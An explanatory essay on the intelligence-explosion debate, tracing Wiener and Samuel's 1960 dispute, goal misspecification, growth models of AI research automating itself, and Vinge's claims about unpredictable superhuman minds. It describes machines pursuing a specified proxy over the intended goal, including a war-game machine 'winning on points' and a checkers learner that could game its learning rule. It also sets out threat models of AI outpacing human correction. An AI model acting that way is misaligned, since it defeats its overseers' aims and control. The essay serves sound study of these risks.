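# Will an intelligence explosion outrun human forecasting, or does AI learn only what it is told to aim at?

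## The dispute and the terms it turns on

An intelligence explosion would be a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the AI research, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. Some researchers expect one and think it would happen too fast, and produce systems too strange, for people to forecast or respond to. Others answer that a machine learns only what people have set it to aim at, which would keep its progress tied to human purposes. Both positions appeared as early as 1960, in an exchange in the journal *Science* between Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), and Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose computer program had learned to play checkers.

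### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the popular assumption that a machine can give out only what people have put in. That assumption goes back at least to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer, and Alan Turing had argued against it in 1950. Wiener's evidence was checkers programs that learned. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, he wrote, they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person might not have foreseen, and so they escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". The phrase overstates what a loss at checkers shows, since the programmer could still switch the computer off. But Wiener thought an off switch might not help, because people might not use it in time.

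Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they might not understand it until after it had finished its task. A driver who brakes on seeing a wall may still hit it. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's gravest case was a learning machine in charge of push-button war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game departed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that where people cannot step in quickly enough, they had better make certain that the machine's purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation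 of it".

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions", which follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also wrote.

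Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel still expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and the rules for rewriting them, and machines that would program other machines or design more powerful ones. This is most of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Good (1962), a British statistician, expected "an explosive development in science" from such a loop. Samuel thought people would first have to show the machine how to do each of these things, which would require them to understand more than they did then, so they would necessarily stay in control. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He guessed that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every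 American having a coronary on the same night.

In his later book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener allowed that the designer builds the machine's unexpected intelligence into it "in one sense". But he argued that a designer who had foreseen every new habit of his program should have no difficulty beating it, and for a considerable period Samuel could not beat his. Samuel was no expert, and by Wiener's account he began winning again after some instruction and practice, though Burck reported the program beating him consistently in 1964. Neither man changed the other's mind. Commenting on an early Wiener paper two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981) still described the later fears as "almost paranoid" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

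Samuel and Wiener were to some extent addressing different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's aims come from. Wiener's is about whether anyone can foresee in time what the machine will do to achieve them, and whether the written aims match what people intended. The two claims are compatible, and the details of the checkers program help show why.

### Who put what into the checkers program

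Samuel described the program in 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. It chose a move by looking ahead, normally at least three moves, and giving each position it reached a score:

score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here P measures the advantage in pieces. Each f is a feature of the board, such as one side's freedom of movement, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it counts for or against. The program played the move that would turn out best if its opponent always picked the reply that was worst for the program.

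The program learned by changing the weights. After each move, it compared the score it had given the board a move earlier with a new score from looking ahead, which it treated as better because it took in more of the game. If the new score was higher, the features that had raised the earlier score deserved more weight and those that had lowered it deserved less; if it was lower, the reverse. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record. Samuel had supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. When a feature repeatedly ranked last, the program moved it to the end of the waiting list and brought in another. For practice, the program played a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, the second version copied its weights.

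In the first series of 28 games, the program's play started out "extremely poor" and improved erratically until it was better than average. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made the procedure more stable and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the learning process had revealed that many of the weights had started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting handicaps as advantages or advantages as handicaps. It never learned to play conventionally. Its openings stayed weak, though its middle game was good, and after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Even so, it learned to play better than Samuel, who wrote it, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

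Samuel chose the aim, the list of features and the rule for learning, and the program learned which features mattered, how much, and in which direction. He considered having it invent features as well, but no satisfactory scheme for doing so existed. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* later reported a much better way of combining the features, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

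Whether Samuel "put in" the weights depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. He never wrote down the final values, and many of the starting ones pointed the wrong way, but the final values did come from applying his rule to his aim. He also described the lesser features as intermediate goals on the way to the main ones, which is close to what he called subsidiary intentions a year later.

### Ability and goal

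Samuel did not let the program change one term, the piece advantage (P). He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. The look-ahead, the list of features and the learning rule would all stay the same.

An ability is what a system can bring about, and a goal is the outcome it uses its abilities to reach. In the checkers program, the two are so separate that changing one sign reverses the goal without affecting the program's capacity to learn. More practice makes the program better at whichever game the sign selects, but does not affect whether that is the right game.

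### How present-day models learn

Samuel also knew of what he called the neural-net approach, which starts with a randomly connected network and shapes it by reward and punishment. In 1959 he expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines but thought it was a long way from practical use. Today's large AI models come from this approach. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, often billions, called parameters, which serve the same purpose as Samuel's weights. The network forms its own features during training, a step Samuel could not mechanise, so nobody has to give it a list.

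Training needs an objective, a quantity that the makers set the process to increase or reduce. Suppose it is an error, L. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures L, and works out for each parameter θ whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Then it moves every parameter a small step in the helpful direction,

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Wiener had defined learning in much the same way, as adjusting a system so that its performance improves by some "criterion of merit". The scores, labels, rewards or prediction errors behind each adjustment make up the training signal.

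A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage up to some point, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. People wrote the passage, but nobody grades the predictions or lists the skills the model should learn. It learns some grammar, facts and arithmetic because they help it predict the next word.

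Developers call the next stage post-training. In one method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer from each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model's parameters to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely. The training signal is therefore the second model's estimate of human approval.

Another method uses no human judge. The model attempts a verifiable task, one whose answers a computer can check easily and reliably, such as writing a formal proof or code with tests. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is the modern method closest to checkers. Wiener remarked that in games there may be great doubt about how to win but none about whether one has won. The same is true of these tasks, so the people who set them need not know how to do them. heise online's *AI Safety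 Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training.

Samuel could point to the one term that fixed his program's goal, but a neural network has no such term. The objective belongs to the training procedure. Once training ends, only the parameters remain, and both the network's abilities and anything one might call its goals are spread through them. Its makers therefore have to find out what it now aims at, even though they know what they trained it on.

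### Intended, specified and learned goals

The intended goal is what an AI system's makers want it to pursue. The specified goal is what they write into the objective or the instructions. The learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues.

Suppose two parents want their daughter to become a good reader, and promise her a coin for every book she finishes. The intended goal is good reading, and the specified goal is finished books. She may start choosing the thinnest books in the library, which earns her coins but does little to make her a better reader. She may also learn a goal that her parents neither intended nor specified. If most of the books in the house are detective stories, she may grow fond of those, and nobody at home can tell because she keeps finishing books. Then she spends a summer with her grandparents, who offer the same coin but own only histories, and she reads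 nothing. Her learned goal was to read detective stories.

Samuel foresaw the thin-book problem in his own program. He intended it to play good checkers, but his learning rule specified that an earlier score should agree with a later one. In a footnote, he pointed out that the program might keep only features unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the two scores would always agree and the program would learn nothing about checkers. He closed this loophole by forcing the score to include the piece advantage. Wiener's war machine has the same gap between goals, since the rules of the war game are its specified goal and the interests of the country are the intended one. The notion of a learned goal is hardly needed for the checkers program, because anyone could read its fixed aim and its 16 weights directly from the machine.

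### The two arguments

Proponents of the explosion argument hold that once AI systems do AI research well enough, each generation will help produce a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. They expect superhuman AI to then arrive faster than people can forecast or respond. They consider this a catastrophic risk because people would have little time to notice and correct anything that had gone wrong.

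Proponents of the specification argument focus instead on how machines learn. Training changes a model only in directions that the objective and the training signal reward, and people choose both. On this view, any gains the model makes, including gains in its ability to do AI research, stay tied to human aims.

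## How AI research done by AI could speed itself up

Good gave the explosion argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it far better than people can.
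3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can design something better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors.
5. This produces an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that step 4 is only implicit in what Good wrote. Step 5 needs a further assumption about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, though Good thought it followed "unquestionably". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives a counterexample. If the first improvement raises a machine's intelligence by half, and each later one is half the size of the one before, the machine can go on improving forever without doubling its intelligence. Good's steps also concern only what the machine could do. Whether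 it designs successors, and what it designs them to aim at, depends on its goals.

Walsh also objected that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability at it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had improved deep learning itself slowly, with no help from better speech recognition. Good's definition avoids this problem, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at improving learning algorithms. Walsh's objection does count against anyone who expects less capable systems to improve themselves, and in 2016 there was little evidence against the objection.

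### A growing research workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, restate the argument without an ultraintelligent machine. The group includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, as AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. This loop can start while people still do much of the work, and it strengthens as AI takes over more of it.

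Chan and colleagues focus on software, by which they mean the algorithms, data, code and procedures used to build AI. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, but it has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

AI could add millions of researchers to the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate holds only if AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems.

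It is debatable whether a million copies of one AI would be as useful as a million researchers. Commenters discussed this under *rebooting the singularity*, a post about a paper by the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. One argued that identical copies lack the varied training and ideas that different people bring. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. Copies of Ava could retrain and think of new things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept increasingly weak candidates. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be as useful as the same number of different researchers, but expected a company full of them to share all of Ava's blind spots.

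Most evidence that AI already does AI research comes from AI companies themselves. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the Anthropic report behind the 26% figure. The company sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks make up the 26%.

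AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. In another trial, an automated pipeline thought up research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. The length of task that AI can complete, which the evaluation nonprofit METR measures in human working time, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would be completing research projects that take people months, though Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative.

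### The growth equation

Suppose AI did take over all the research. Whether progress then sped up or petered out would depend mainly on one number. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the gain per year, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is 1, the growth rate stays at k, so growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A grows. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

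In that last case the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. A small gain dA takes dA/(kA^p) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA/(kA^p) = 1/((p − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. At time T the equation has a singularity in the mathematical sense. (Futurists such as Vernor Vinge use the word for something else, a point beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs.)

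Suppose that efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate, though the estimates it lists range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Tripling means that e^g = 3, so g is about 1.1.

| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Growth in the first 18 months | Time to infinity |
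|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 4.6-fold | never |
| 1 | the same | 5.2-fold | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 7.4-fold | about 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 32-fold | about 1.8 years |

After 18 months, growth at p = 1.2 is less than twice as far along as growth at p = 0.9, even though the first is heading for infinity and the second is slowing down. Someone watching the early months could easily mistake one for the other.

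Economists get p from a model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives p = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

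Ord uses r for the exponent, here called p, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. The two numbers cross 1 at the same point but can otherwise differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 but the exponent is only 1.2. In the worked example, mistakenly using 1.5 as the exponent would predict infinity in 1.8 years instead of 4.5. Readers should therefore check how each paper defines r before comparing figures. From here on, r means the returns to research effort.

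Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes both r and p about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

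The 17-month estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the starting rate is a tripling each year, rather than the faster doubling every 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it means that doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Past data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than either number alone, so one could reasonably keep r at 1.39 and set λ to 1, which would raise the estimate to about 23 months.

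### Diminishing returns

The most familiar objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad adds that handing the problem to AI would not help, because the problem itself is difficult, no matter who works on it.

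Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but the growth model already includes this as β. Semiconductor companies had to hire their extra researchers, whereas in an AI loop each improvement supplies more research labour. The dispute is over r, which measures whether that labour grows quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

The estimates of r are not very precise. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Tadepalli lists another estimate, from computer chess, with a central value of 0.83. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Some advances, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), bring large gains only when computing power is plentiful. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from more chips, which would make r look too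 high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers.

On balance, the evidence suggests that r would be above 1 at first, but it does not show that r would stay there. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI will reach physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

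### Why a true singularity is hard to reach

The calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up in 17 months reaches infinity two months later. No one seems to expect that to happen. Ord's paper explains one reason it would not, even if there were no limit on how good AI could get.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the next one. But AI research happens in rounds. A person or an AI designs a change, trains or adjusts a model, and only then has a better model to work with. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement in that period is also finite.

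If a system starts with ability 1 and gains the square of its current ability in each round, its ability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, 3,263,442. If the same growth were continuous, ability would be infinite by the end of the first round. With separate rounds of three months each, ability takes 15 months to pass three million and never becomes infinite.

A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to get shorter quickly. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time. But if the rounds shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first one's length,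 their total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If generation times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, there is no singularity even when ability multiplies by 2^A each time. If they shrink as 1/n^1.01, gains as small as 1/n are enough. Since generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion would by default grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity.

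The longest step in the loop today appears to be the training run, which can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by finding ways to reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such methods can go. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out soon if the model stays the same.

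In Ord's sketch of how this might go, progress starts at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens each round of research, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, then flattens as AI nears some ceiling. Abilities never become infinite on this path, but that does little to weaken the explosion argument, which needs only an acceleration too fast for people to keep up with. The term "intelligence explosion" is used for both ideas. Cunningham and colleagues define it as abilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean only the acceleration. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) reserves "intelligence singularity" for the infinite case.

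### How large an explosion

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a bigger claim than the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad notes that a well-known 1960 projection had world population becoming infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

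Thorstad also examines the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than the average person but designed a computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It cannot show that returns would hold up over many rounds of self-improvement.

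Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Walsh would not necessarily disagree, since he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only the runaway growth. In his reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepted that runaway growth might not happen but leaned towards thinking it would.

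The weaker claim seems the right one to test, because a company whose AI made five years of progress in one year would worry regulators and rivals whether or not the resulting system was a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

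Whether growth in AI ability looks steady or exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence. Researchers usually avoid the problem by modelling growth in efficiency, which they can at least try to measure. Ord warns that such models describe an efficiency explosion, and that it takes a further argument to show that intelligence would explode too.

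### Efficiency and capability

Walsh argued that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. By the same reasoning, a million AI systems that cannot do some part of AI research will not manage it together. Tadepalli similarly objects that, in the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

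Thorstad describes the problem as one of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be the tasks that still need people. If that share shrank to 1%, the maximum speedup would rise to a hundredfold, so how quickly automation spreads matters as well as how much of the work it already covers.

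Tadepalli's model uses two measures of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, with no additional AI workers. Progress accelerates only if both improve quickly enough, and whichever improves more slowly limits the pace.

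For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. For capability, he combines METR's task lengths with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work left to people, which gives a return of 3.45 against the same threshold. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

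Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. So the tasks that AI cannot yet do, which sceptics often emphasise, look like less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI on the tasks it can do. That result depends on AI continuing to automate the remaining tasks at the recent rate. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

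### Computing power and data

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used around 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

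It is unclear whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. But some improvements have benefits that appear only at large scale, so small trials could miss them.

The transformer raises a related problem. If better algorithms pay off only with more computing power, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent algorithms and gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful possibility, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever-larger computers because they knew larger computers were coming. With a fixed stock, they might look for a different kind. On the evidence so far, limited computing power is probably the obstacle most likely to stop a software explosion, and the one for which better data would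 help most.

Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to provide enough training data for even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on tasks whose answers can be checked. Much of AI research suits this method too, since an AI can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improves. A comparable test in biology may take months in a laboratory.

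An explosion might therefore be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion requires only the narrow capabilities to feed back into AI research. In principle, AI could improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and optimising its own code, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Discoveries in one area, such as how to learn from far fewer examples, might also help in others.

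The same unevenness could end an acceleration early. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI speeds up only one. Total cost falls quickly until nearly all of it comes from the other process, and then it stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures.

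Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. To sustain the loop, those 7 points have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up from using AI at about fourfold, or 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. So the loop was not yet sustaining itself over that period, though they expect the gain per point to be rising as AI takes on more of the work.

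## What can and cannot be forecast about a smarter system

Ord's and Tadepalli's growth models concern how fast AI would improve. Forecasting what the improved AI would do is a separate problem, and a person can be good at one and hopeless at the other.

People can ask four questions about the future of any AI system: when and how fast its abilities will grow, which abilities will appear, what it will do step by step, and how things will turn out. With chess computers in the 1980s, someone might have asked when a machine would beat the world champion, which parts of the game machines would master first, which move a machine would play next, and who would win the game.

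### Vinge's wall

The best-known claim that people cannot see past the arrival of superhuman minds comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where people must throw out their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future".

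Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's recollection of trying to write a story about a human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge thought people could forecast some things about the singularity, but not what would follow it. He gave a 25-year range for when it would happen and expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

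His reasons were mostly analogies. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He argued that machines running such trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from animals. He did not think speed alone would be enough, since a dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. These analogies suggest how large the gap might be, but a large gap does not by itself make prediction impossible.

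There is a stricter argument for the wall, which an entry on the forum LessWrong sets out in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a person could always predict what a more intelligent mind would do.
2. In any situation, that person could work out what the other mind would do and then do the same.
3. The person would therefore act as intelligently as the other mind.
4. By assumption the person is less intelligent, so the person cannot always predict it.

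Arbital applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played less well than it did, so they could not have foreseen all its moves. Wiener had used the same reasoning against Samuel, writing that a designer who had foreseen every new habit of his checkers program should have no difficulty beating it.

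The argument is sound, but it proves less than Vinge claimed. It rules out predicting every move, but many moves may still be predictable. A beginner can see that a grandmaster whose queen has just been taken will probably take the opponent's queen in return. In games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, a superior mind cannot surprise anyone. Most importantly, the argument applies only to predicting what a mind will do, not to predicting how things will turn out.

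### Vinge's critics

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Vinge was used to meeting people who doubted that machines could ever match the human mind. He noted in his replies that these commenters mostly accepted that they could, but objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

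Hanson objected to comparing people faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with people. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything, while a creature capable of abstract understanding can understand minds above its own level, at least in general terms. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point.

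The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the wall is literal and nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody can tell which present actions would help. Bostrom thought a good deal could be known. The first superintelligence would get its values from the people who built it, unless they made a serious mistake, and it would have the power to make the world fit those values. So a forecaster should work out what the builders will value. Bostrom admitted that this might not help much in practice, since a person could know the values and still be unable to calculate how the world should be arranged to serve them best.

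Vinge retreated to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had borrowed the word "singularity" to mean a point where a smooth, simple model stops working, and he denied that anything would become infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had found the milder view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition behind it. If the change came gradually, he thought speculating about what such minds would be like was a matter of life and death.

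In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim, "less understandable", but it doesn't specify which things become harder to understand, and chess is a good place to look for an answer.

### Predicting the result without the moves

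In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), one of the first people to work on the risks of superhuman AI, asked what it meant for him to believe that Kasparov was better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. He said he was far too weak a player to tell their chess apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both.

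He answered that he expected the game to end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He could not say which one, or how Kasparov would get there. But his expectation was a real forecast, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would have counted against it.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that it will end up at the airport. He would be equally confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took entirely different roads. Astronomers forecast the positions of the planets by working forward from where they are now, whereas Yudkowsky can forecast the car's destination without knowing its starting point or route.

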